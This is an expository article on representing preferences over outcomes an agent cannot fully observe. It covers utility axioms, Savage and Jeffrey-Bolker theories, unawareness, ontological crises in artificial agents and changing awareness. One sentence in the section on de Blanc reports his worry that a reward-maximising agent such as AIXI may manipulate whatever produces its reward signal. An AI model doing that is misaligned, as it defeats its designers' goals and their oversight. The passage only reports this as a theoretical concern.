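# Representing an agent's preferences over outcomes it cannot fully observe

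## What a utility function assumes about outcomes

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and preferences. The agent is usually a person, but it may also be an organisation or a computer program. The theory's central tool is the utility function, which assigns a real number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, meaning the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. The tool works well when the agent can list the outcomes in advance. Often it cannot, because it sees only part of an outcome, describes it roughly, or has never thought of it. Over time, it also comes to distinguish and imagine more outcomes. Economists, philosophers and theorists of artificial agents have proposed several ways to represent preferences under these conditions, most of which modify the standard theory.

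An outcome, also called a consequence, is what the agent's preferences are ultimately about. A state is a way the world might be that determines what each act leads to, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates these terms with a walk. Going out without an umbrella leads to a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not, while taking the umbrella leads to a merely comfortable stroll either way. The agent weakly prefers option A to option B if she finds A at least as desirable as B. She is indifferent if she also weakly prefers B to A, and strictly prefers A if she does not. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that motivates the agent, including moral commitments as well as bodily cravings, so she need not be selfish.

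### Measuring utility with lotteries

A ranking of outcomes fixes only the order of their numbers, which is not enough to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble offers even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the agent's ranking of the four outcomes but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

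Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got round this by looking at the agent's attitude to lotteries. Take a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. Now offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok must have the same value as the lottery:

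u(Bangkok) = 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4.

The method also works for outcomes outside the range of the two anchors. Suppose she prefers Dakar to all three cities. We then find the probability x at which she is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and a lottery that gives Dakar with probability x and Amsterdam otherwise. Since x · u(Dakar) = 1, the utility of Dakar is 1/x, which is 2 if x is 1/2 and 1,000 if x is 1/1,000.

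The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, the same answers put Bangkok at 4, and every new number is four times the old one plus one. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation. It changes the expected utility of every lottery in the same way, so their order stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related like this too. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" is meaningless, but intervals can still be compared. Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either utility scale. An outcome therefore has a utility only relative to other outcomes on the same scale, which matters a good deal when outcomes are added or redescribed.

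### The axioms

The calibration assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences permit this assumption if and only if they meet four conditions.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If preference is just a disposition to choose, this holds automatically, because the agent must make some choice. If preference is a judgement, completeness is much less obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the question of whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

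Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The usual defence is the money pump. An agent who weakly prefers B to A and C to B, yet strictly prefers A to C, will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to get A back.

Independence requires that if the agent weakly prefers A to B, she also weakly prefers a lottery between A and some third option C to the same lottery with B in place of A. Many people violate this condition in a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais, one version of which uses a hundred tickets. They choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble that pays $2,400 on 66 tickets, $2,500 on 33 and nothing on one. But they also choose a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets over one that pays $2,400 on 34, where both pay nothing on the rest. The two problems differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay,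 and within each problem those tickets pay the same whichever option one picks.

The Archimedean axiom, or continuity, requires that no outcome be so good or bad that every chance of it, however small, outweighs all lesser differences. Most people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, which means accepting a small risk of death for ten dollars, though few would accept that gamble if it were described to them that way. Without the axiom, the calibration can fail. If the traveller would give up a guaranteed trip to Cardiff for any chance of Dakar, however small, u(Dakar) would have to exceed 1/x for every positive x, and no real number does.

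Given a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility, and that function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. (The theorem also needs an agent who treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities.)

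### What Savage added, and what stayed fixed

Casino lotteries come with known probabilities, and most decisions do not. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with acts and derived the probabilities from the agent's preferences along with the utilities. An agent who would sooner stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. If her preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function P over states, her subjective probability, and a utility function u over outcomes, unique up to a positive affine transformation. She then ranks each act f by

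U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s.

The step from staking a prize to holding a belief works only if the prize is equally good whichever state obtains. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" will not do as an outcome; "I drink lemonade in hot weather" might. In general the outcomes have to be specific in every respect that matters to the agent. Allais's choosers can even be made to fit the axioms in this way, if "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" counts as a worse outcome than plain nothing. The detail has a price, however. Savage needed preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. (Richard Jeffrey's theory, which values propositions in place of complete outcomes, has no need of such acts.)

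An outcome must be what *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls a concern, a proposition that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. If someone cares only about avoiding pain and being admired, she has four concerns. Their utilities might be 5 for being admired without pain, 1 for being admired in pain, 0 for neither and −5 for pain without admiration. "Being in pain" is not a concern, because it leaves open whether she is admired.

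Both versions of the theory rest on one fixed set of outcomes that contain everything the agent cares about. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a gradual move towards the agent's own point of view. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, only the strength of desire came from the agent. Savage and Jeffrey added belief, but the possibilities still came from outside the agent. Savage confined his theory to what he called a small world, and Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that he thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply it elsewhere. On Binmore's reading, a world is small when the agent can examine in advance every piece of information she might ever receive and make her judgements about all of them consistent. Savage's axioms formally demand less of outcomes than this ideal. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under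 changing awareness*, notes that they can hold with as few as two crude outcomes, but that they make no provision for outcomes or states that change.

### Three ways for an outcome to be hidden

Sometimes part of the outcome has not happened yet. A woman moves to another city for a job. After a year she knows her salary and her colleagues, but she also cares about the friendships and career that the move will bring over the next thirty years. Most of that is still in the future, so she could not fully describe the outcome however closely she examined the present. She can treat her life so far as a lottery over the ways it might continue, provided she has a probability for each continuation and a utility for each completed life.

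An outcome may also be coarse, meaning that it is only partly described and covers many more detailed outcomes. In Dietrich's example, someone chooses what to cook but forgets to ask how salty it will taste, so "the dish" covers both a pleasant meal and an inedible one. The utility of a coarse outcome depends on both the agent's preferences over the detailed outcomes and how likely the agent thinks each one is. With the utilities above, being in pain could be worth anything from −5 to 1, depending on how likely the agent thinks admiration is.

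The agent may also never have conceived of the outcome, as with a flavour unlike anything she has tasted. Steele and Stefánsson observe that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the climate effects of burning coal instead played no part in the decision, although avoiding them now looks like one of the best reasons for it. Lotteries are little help in measuring preferences over such an outcome, because offering it as a prize requires describing it to the agent, who is then no longer unaware of it.

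When an agent's awareness grows, the set of outcomes can change by refinement, which splits a known possibility into finer ones, or by expansion, which adds a missing possibility. The same discovery can count as either. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat invasive prickly pear cactus, then realises that the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest. This discovery refines her old outcome "cactus eradicated" if that outcome didn't specify what happens to native plants, but it is an expansion if she had tacitly taken the outcome to include the moth being harmless.

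### Uncertainty and unawareness

Before that discovery, the conservationist was already uncertain in a way that decision theory handles easily. Suppose she gives the moth a 0.6 chance of eating the cactus in a drought and 0.9 otherwise, and thinks a drought is as likely as not. Her overall probability is 0.75, and she knows today that a forecast will move it to 0.6 or 0.9. She has no such plan for learning that the moth is a pest. She gives that possibility no probability, not even a low one, because her model of the problem doesn't include it.

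*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes lacking information from lacking a conception. Under risk, an agent conceives of all the relevant contingencies and can assign them probabilities; under ambiguity, she conceives of them but struggles to assign probabilities; under unawareness, she does not conceive of some of them. Unawareness also differs from assigning probability zero, because someone who gives an event probability zero is certain of its negation and will bet on it. In separate work on preferences, Schipper characterises an agent as unaware of an event when the event and its negation are both null, meaning that what an act yields under either makes no difference to her choices. No single probability function can reproduce that pattern, since the two probabilities must add up to one.

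Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini found in 1998 that a standard model with one state space has no room for unawareness at all. The proof that Schipper gives needs four assumptions about an agent:

- If she is unaware of an event, she does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it.
- She never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is unaware of that unawareness too.
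- She knows whatever is true in every state.

Suppose an agent is unaware of some event E, and let F be the event that she is unaware of E. She is also unaware of F, so she does not know that she does not know F. But she does not know F in any state. "She does not know F" is therefore true in every state, and she knows whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she does not know F. This contradiction means that she cannot be unaware of any event. One can dispute the assumptions, but economists have mostly responded by replacing the single state space with several, some richer than others.

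### When the model changes under the values

The problem is practical for people who build artificial agents, because they have to write down the agent's goal in some vocabulary. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the usual picture, in which the agent receives only noisy, incomplete observations of the state of the world. Its world model has one rule for which states produce which observations and another for how actions change the state. Its utility function is defined on trajectories, and the world model supplies their probabilities, but the actual world may not match that model. *Values*, a reference page on the theory of agents, concludes that an agent's values have to be stated in terms of a compressed and probably lossy model, and that some of the changes learning makes to the model may leave the old values without a meaning.

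An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology (the set of states and objects in its model) in which the outcomes it valued are no longer clearly defined. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which describes an agent that is taught classical physics and given the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. This change is more drastic than refining or expanding a model, which leaves the old outcomes recognisable.

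De Blanc's remedy is to translate the utility function U from the agent's old model to its new one. A map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the new state's utility is the expected value of U under that distribution. He chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five cells. The best result of ten computer searches matched the ends of the two corridors and divided the new middle cell almost evenly between the two inner cells of the old corridor. The right-hand end kept utility 1 and every other cell got 0, as one would hope.

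That goal was easy to carry over because the agent can see when it is at an end. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, and nothing in the old goal determines whether 0.5 is right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and becomes intractable for large models. An alternative is to define utility on the agent's percepts, which do not change with the model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc objects that the signal is only a proxy for the world the designers care about, and that the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

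### Three questions in one

Whether real-valued utilities suffice depends on three conditions, and the lottery calibration can fail on any one of them. First, the domain must be fixed. The traveller's answers are useful only if Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are on her list and mean the same to her when she chooses as when she was asked. Second, her preferences must be complete. She might prefer Bangkok to any lottery with less than a 0.6 chance of Cardiff, prefer the lottery when that chance is above 0.9, and have no view in between, in which case her preferences fit a range of numbers instead of a single one. Third, her preferences must be Archimedean, so that some chance of Dakar is small enough to be worth less than Cardiff.

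Whether an agent has conceived of every outcome doesn't determine whether its preferences are complete or Archimedean. An agent who has conceived of every outcome may still be unable to compare two of them, and one whose awareness keeps growing may have complete and Archimedean preferences at every moment. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up both completeness and the Archimedean axiom, but leaves open what to do when the definition of a state of the world changes over time.

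## Valuing propositions instead of complete worlds

Savage's theory requires outcomes that settle everything the agent cares about. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without this requirement, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out axioms for it. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the agent ranks propositions, which are descriptions that may be true or false, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the umbrella". Each proposition has a probability and a desirability, which is how much the agent values its being true. States, acts and outcomes are all propositions, and an act differs from the others only in that the agent can make it true.

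### Averaging over the ways something can be true

Savage once gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp, so how good the swim seems to her depends on how likely she thinks cramp is. Jeffrey's theory builds this dependence into every value. If A and B are incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be true, the desirability V of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

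V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Let A be "I swim and do not get cramp", with probability 0.3 and desirability 10. Let B be "I swim and get cramp", with probability 0.1 and desirability −10. "I swim" amounts to "A or B", so its desirability is

(0.3 · 10 − 0.1 · 10) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 2 / 0.4 = 5.

Dividing the result by 0.4 gives the expected value given that she swims. This value doesn't depend on what might happen if she stays at home.

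The −10 is also an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. Suppose she assigns drowning a probability of 0.01 and a desirability of −100, and cramp without drowning a probability of 0.09 and a desirability of 0. Their probability-weighted average is −10, and averaging all three ways of swimming still gives 5. A coherent agent gets the same desirability for a proposition however finely she divides it into incompatible parts. Jeffrey uses desirability at every level of detail, whereas Savage distinguished the utility of an outcome from the expected utility of an act.

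### The axioms

The propositions form a Boolean algebra, a collection that contains "not A" whenever it contains A, and "A or B" whenever it contains both. (Bolker's algebra also contains the disjunction of any infinite set of its members.) The algebra is also atomless, meaning that every proposition except the contradiction can be made more specific without becoming contradictory, so none describes a whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies this assumption by noting that one can split any way for a proposition to be true according to how some coin would land if tossed, and then split each half with another toss. Broome stresses that such an algebra contains no outcomes whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs.

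The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, much as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Two further axioms replace independence.

Averaging requires that if the agent prefers A to an incompatible proposition B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them, and that if she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B". This is much weaker than independence, which covers mixtures of two options in any proportions. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent's probabilities for A and B fix their weights in "A or B". People who make Allais's choices violate independence but do not directly violate averaging.

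Impartiality is harder to motivate. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, A and B, and prefers them to, or disprefers them to, a third proposition C that is incompatible with both. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", the axiom requires her to remain indifferent when any other such proposition replaces C. The axiom rests on a test for equal probability. Let A and B have desirability 0, and let C have desirability 10 and probability 0.1. If A has probability 0.1, "A or C" has desirability 5. If B has probability 0.3, "B or C" has desirability only 2.5, because C makes up a smaller share of it. Indifference between the two combinations therefore shows that A and B are equally probable, and the result should be the same whichever C one uses. This explanation assumes the averaging formula that the axioms are meant to establish. Jeffrey admitted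 as much: "The axiom is there because we need it." Broome replies that Savage's corresponding postulate has the same defect.

Averaging also excludes propositions with probability zero. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be as desirable as A, even when the agent prefers A to B. The theory excludes infinite values for a similar reason. Jeffrey's theory doesn't need ultimate outcomes, but it still assumes that preferences are complete and values are real numbers.

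Jeffrey also gives up gambles, which removes impossible acts like Savage's example of hot-weather lemonade on a cold day. His agent ranks only propositions that she thinks possible, with the probabilities she actually gives them. He regarded this as the theory's main advantage.

### How much the ranking determines

Bolker proved that preferences satisfying these axioms have a representation by a probability function and a desirability function. Fewer comparisons go into the ranking, however, so it fixes the numbers less tightly than in Savage's theory. Put the zero of desirability at a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "it rains or it does not". Then the functions

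P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · V(A)) and V′(A) = a · V(A) / (1 + c · V(A))

represent the same preferences as P and V, for any positive a and any c that keeps every new probability positive.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, gives an example in his essay *probability is real and value is complex* that shows how much the numbers can change. A traveller can go left or right but is unsure which of two worlds she is in. In one, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. She gives the four combinations of world and path equal probability. The last two columns follow from the formulas above with a = 1 and c = −0.5.

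| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Right, badlands | 0.25 | −1 | 0.38 | −0.67 |
| Right, village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Left, swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.4 |
| Go left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Go right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.56 | −0.22 |

Both pairs of functions put the six propositions in the same order, and on both she should go left. But they represent her beliefs differently. With P, her path gives her no evidence about which world she is in, whereas with P′, going left raises the probability of the world with the swamp to 0.71. The intervals of value also differ. The village is three quarters of the way from the badlands to the golden city on V, but only half of the way on V′. When the traveller in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory placed Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, that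 fraction was a fact about her preferences, but here the fraction depends partly on the numbers chosen to represent them.

The choice of c = −0.5 works only if every proposition has a desirability below 2, since otherwise some new probability would be zero or negative. A positive c likewise requires a lower limit on desirability. If the agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0. Her probabilities are then unique, and her desirabilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other ways to restore uniqueness. James Joyce adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, and Richard Bradley adds conditionals ("if A, then B") to the things she ranks. Joyce doubts that the original lack of uniqueness is a fault, because he sees no reason why preferences alone should reveal exact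 beliefs.

Another objection is that Jeffrey's formula confuses evidence with causation. Broome considers someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who thinks much as she does. If both act nicely, each gets 5. If both act nastily, each gets 1. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that her twin will act as she does. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 4.5 and acting nastily 1.6. Yet her choice has no influence on her twin's, and acting nastily gets her more whatever the twin does. Broome accepts that this may be a serious objection to using the formula to guide decisions, but not to using it as a theory of value. Acting nicely has a high desirability because it would be good news to learn that she was going to do so. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* also separates the framework from the rule for choosing.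 An agent can hold her beliefs and values in Jeffrey's form and still choose by a rule that considers only what her acts cause.

### Demski's case against reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to attack a view that he calls reductive utility. He attributes three tenets to it:

- An agent's beliefs concern worlds, and a world is more or less a complete physical configuration of the universe.
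- A utility function from worlds to real numbers represents the agent's preferences.
- The function is computable, which means that a program could calculate the utility of any world as precisely as one likes.

Each tenet has some appeal. If the universe consists of some basic stuff, a full list of facts about that stuff seems to settle everything an agent could have beliefs about. Utility can then depend only on what is in the list. An agent who cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and once she knows all the physical facts, she has nothing left to be uncertain about in her values. Computability also looks harmless, because an agent presumably has to calculate with her utility function to use it.

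Demski starts from the agent instead of the universe. The agent's beliefs are about things she can think about. She infers both tables and quarks from experience, so neither has a privileged place in her beliefs. Her beliefs are therefore about propositions, which Demski calls events. A world would be an event specific enough to settle every question. The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms do not assume that such events exist, and none can exist if the algebra of events is atomless.

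Without complete worlds, a utility function on worlds has nothing to assign numbers to. Demski argues that the agent does not need one. She chooses between acts by comparing the events that they make true, and the averaging rule directly constrains the values of those events. If she values "I swim" at 5 and "I swim and get cramp" at −10, the rule and the probabilities determine the value of "I swim and do not get cramp". She does not need to derive any of these three values from the values of complete worlds. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. He adds that an agent can sometimes compute and update such expectations even when no program could compute the utility of a complete world.

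The argument shows that complete worlds are unnecessary, which is a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests. If an agent does have probabilities and utilities for worlds, the desirability of any event with positive probability is her expected utility given that the event occurs, and these desirabilities also obey the averaging rule. Demski denies that the values of events must be derived from something more basic, and someone who thinks in terms of worlds can agree with him without giving up her utility function.

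The tenets can also be accepted or rejected separately. In a later comment, Demski said that he had wanted to make three separate points and had set up a false dichotomy to illustrate them. One was that beliefs can apply directly to events, and another was that utilities can too. The third was that uncomputable utility functions seem strange if utility belongs to worlds, but more natural if the agent works only with expectations about events. Someone might accept the points about events and still insist on computability, or keep a utility function on worlds while rejecting the physical description of them. For example, the woman who moves to another city for a job could assign utilities to complete lives described in terms of friendship and work rather than particles. Demski also noted that Jeffrey had most of the essay's insights several decades earlier.

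### Which language, and what happens when it changes

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Demski's essay, accepts his complaint about ontology. If an agent's utility depends on microscopic physics, the agent risks an ontological crisis whenever its physics improves. It would be more natural to state the agent's preferences in terms of what it cares about, such as human welfare or paperclips. But Kosoy thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers at best a hint of a solution. She thinks a complete solution would specify the language in which the agent constructs its propositions and how their desirabilities change with observation, and would include a proof that such an agent has some useful properties.

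When an agent already has a proposition for what she observes, the standard approach is to condition on it. Suppose the swimmer learns that she will not get cramp and conditions her probabilities on that fact. The desirability of swimming rises from 5 to 10, which was the old desirability of swimming without cramp. The calculation does not use a utility function over worlds.

The question about language is harder. De Blanc's agent, which had to keep a region at a certain temperature, could use a sentence like "the region is at 20 degrees" both before and after it learns quantum physics. Jeffrey's axioms constrain the agent's values at each time separately, so they do not determine whether the sentence still expresses the same proposition, or whether it should keep its old desirability. An agent that values propositions instead of worlds does not need to translate a utility function on physical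 configurations, but it still has to translate its propositions.

Kosoy also denies that an agent must abandon its utility function when its ontology changes. The agent might define utility on the concepts it began with, and treat a new physics as a more detailed account of what those concepts describe. The domain of the utility function then stays the same while the rest of the model grows. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps a utility function but uses a different kind of expectation, and she acknowledges caveats. If she is right, Demski's problem comes from tying utility to microscopic physics, not from using a utility function.

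### Coarse outcomes and missing ones

The Jeffrey-Bolker theory can handle coarse outcomes with little difficulty. Dietrich's cook, who forgot to ask how salty the dish would be, can value "I cook the dish" without specifying its saltiness. If she later distinguishes a pleasant version from an inedible one, the probability-weighted average of their desirabilities must equal the desirability she gave the original proposition, unless her opinions have changed. Likewise, the woman with the new job can value "I move to the city" while thirty years of consequences remain uncertain.

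London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the theory to agents who draw such distinctions as they go. Their agent starts with a coarse algebra, which is part of a much richer one. She can refine an act A by noticing two ways to carry it out, A₁ and A₂. She doesn't yet know what these will be, but she has beliefs about how probable and how desirable they might turn out to be. London and Mohseni require that her present value for A equal the value she expects it to have after refinement:

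V(A) = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂],

where u₁ and u₂ are the values she will give to A₁ and A₂, q is the probability she will give to A₁ if she does A, and E is her present expectation. If she expected A to look better on reflection, she should already value it more.

They prove that refining the act she currently thinks best has a positive expected value, as long as refinement uses no resources and she thinks that A₁ and A₂ might differ in value. They illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange and at first consider only dividing it or fighting over it. The two then realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Suppose the baker values "divide the orange" at 5. She thinks there is an even chance that closer thought will reveal two equally probable ways to divide it, worth 8 and 2, and otherwise expects both ways to be worth 5. Refinement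 leaves the expected average at 5, but she can choose the better way once she sees it, so her expected value is 0.5 · 8 + 0.5 · 5 = 6.5. The general proof relies on the fact that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater whenever they differ and both have some weight. If each refinement uses resources and successive refinements bring smaller gains, she should stop when the next expected gain is worth less than the resources it would use.

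The baker benefits from the finer options because she can pursue whichever she likes, provided that they are hers to choose. The cook who learns that her dish may be inedible gains nothing in this way if she cannot influence the salt. More important for agents with limited awareness, London and Mohseni assume the rich algebra from the start. It contains every proposition that the agent could ever come to consider, and she gradually discovers more of it. They can even treat a wholly new act as a refinement of a catch-all, "some act I have not yet contemplated", but this requires her to have a value for the catch-all, which is itself difficult.

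The Jeffrey-Bolker theory itself has no second, background algebra. Before the conservationist realised that her moth might become a pest, "the moth eats native plants" was not among her propositions. An atomless algebra contains infinitely many refinements of "the cactus is gone", but that doesn't help, because she could keep splitting that proposition by the results of further coin tosses without ever reaching one about native plants. When she does think of native plants, she needs a new algebra, and the axioms don't constrain how its values relate to the old ones.

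Her ranking also doesn't show whether she has dismissed a possibility or never conceived of it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts it as a virtue that the algebra contains everything the agent can entertain and nothing she thinks impossible. This spares her from ranking absurd gambles, but it leaves out the pest scenario whether she is certain it will not happen or has never thought of it.

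One could add a separate account of awareness. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) replaces complete states with possibilities that may leave questions open, and records at each possibility which others the agent is aware of. If a possibility settles that she is aware of another, so does every more detailed version of it. If it doesn't settle this, some more detailed version settles that she is unaware. A modeller can then describe what the conservationist has missed, but the modeller has to supply the missing possibility, as in London and Mohseni's theory.

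### Building outcomes from the agent's own language

A representation of preferences can also start from the agent's language. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, observe that people facing real decisions are not given a list of states and outcomes. An investor thinks in sentences such as "the broker recommends IBM" and "use my cash to buy IBM". In their model, she has a finite set of basic tests, which are statements about the world, and a finite set of basic actions. She ranks simple programs built from them, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, else do nothing". She also has what they call a theory, the set of tests she takes to be true in any case.

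The states then come from her own vocabulary. With n basic tests, there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers, minus any that her theory rules out. Each combination is as specific as her language allows, whereas there is no limit to how specific Jeffrey's propositions can be.

The main axiom, cancellation, applies to two equally long lists of programs that prescribe each action the same number of times for every combination of answers. For instance, "buy" and "do nothing" match the pair "if the broker recommends IBM, buy, else do nothing" and "if the broker recommends IBM, do nothing, else buy", because each list contains one "buy" and one "do nothing" whatever the broker recommends. If the agent weakly prefers every program on the first list except the last to its counterpart on the second, she must weakly prefer the last program on the second list to the last program on the first.

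Blume and colleagues prove that an agent with complete preferences satisfies cancellation if and only if one can construct states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function such that she ranks programs by expected utility. The combinations of answers that fit her theory can serve as the states. With incomplete preferences, a stronger form of cancellation yields a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function, and she prefers one program to another when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair.

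The probabilities and utilities are even less determinate than Bolker's. Suppose the investor has one test t and two actions, a and b, and ranks the programs in the order a, "if t then a else b", "if t then b else a", b. Any probability for t above one half and any two utilities that make the outcome of a better than that of b will together represent this ranking. The set of outcomes is not unique either. Blume and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to talk about the agent's beliefs and desires only if something outside the theory justifies the chosen set of outcomes.

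In return, the theory can represent misunderstandings that the usual models exclude. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients survive the treatment and 34 are alive after five years, against 100 and 22 for radiation. Others read the same figures as deaths. Of those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about mortality. If outcomes are facts about patients, the two groups faced the same choice and their answers look inconsistent. Blume and colleagues treat "90 live" and "10 die" as separate tests. A person whose own theory of the world does not include the equivalence of the two tests can prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other, and still maximise expected utility over the states she distinguishes.

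This answers Kosoy's question about language, since the agent's tests and actions are the language. It also makes a change in awareness easy to identify. If the conservationist adds the test "the moth eats native plants", each of her old states splits in two, and she can form new programs, such as "if the moth eats native plants, do nothing, else release it". Her old preferences don't determine how to rank most of these programs. Blume and colleagues recognise the issue in an example where someone first judges broadly why a car failed and then faces more specific questions about the fault. The later questions add possibilities to that person's language, but Blume and colleagues leave the effect on the person's judgements to another paper.

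## Revising utilities when outcomes are redescribed

When an agent starts to describe outcomes differently, she needs utilities for the new descriptions. Savage's axioms do not determine how these should relate to her old utilities, because they apply to a single set of outcomes and states. Dietrich extends the theory to an agent whose outcomes and states change. At any moment she ranks acts by expected utility, as in Savage's theory, but the extended theory also links her utilities and probabilities at one moment to those at another.

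### One world under several descriptions

The theory starts with a set of contexts. A context can be a moment in the agent's life, a way of presenting a choice to her, or anything else that affects what she has in mind. The theory also includes fully detailed outcomes and states, which Dietrich calls objective. In each context, the agent's own outcomes are non-overlapping groups of objective outcomes, and her own states are non-overlapping groups of objective states. She need not think of them as groups. For example, someone can value "having close friends" as a single thing, with no idea of the many situations that fit the phrase.

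An agent's description can be coarse or incomplete. In one of Dietrich's examples, a planner chooses where to build a nuclear power plant on an island. His states are coarse if he treats a tsunami as one possibility without asking which direction it would come from, and incomplete if he has not thought of tsunamis at all. Outcomes can also be coarse or incomplete. Besides refinement and expansion, the theory covers an agent who forgets possibilities or returns to a coarser description.

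Some acts depend on distinctions that the agent is not making. Suppose a bet will make her rich if a coin lands heads and poor if it lands tails, and will also make her ill if the weather is cold. She can represent the bet if she distinguishes rich from poor and heads from tails, although her version omits the illness. If she is not thinking about the coin, she cannot represent the bet, and the theory does not predict whether she would take it. Dietrich suggests that such cases may be rare, because people tend to think of a coin toss when one of their options depends on it.

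### Savage's axioms across contexts

There are six axioms, one for each of Savage's:

1. In every context, the agent's preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
2. Her preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. What the acts yield in the other states makes no difference, and neither does the way she describes those states.
3. She ranks any two outcomes the same way given any event, unless the event makes no difference to her preferences.
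4. Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes, even when the prizes come from different contexts with the same states.
5. In every context, she strictly prefers some act to another.
6. If she prefers one act to another, one can divide the detailed states into events so minor that putting any outcome she likes or dislikes on one of them, in either act, would not change her preference.

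The argument relies mainly on the second axiom. Savage already held that if two acts have the same outcomes when it does not rain, those outcomes are irrelevant to the choice between them. Dietrich adds that it is also irrelevant whether the agent thinks of dry weather as one state or as 17. So if she can conceive of two acts in each of two contexts, she ranks them the same way in both.

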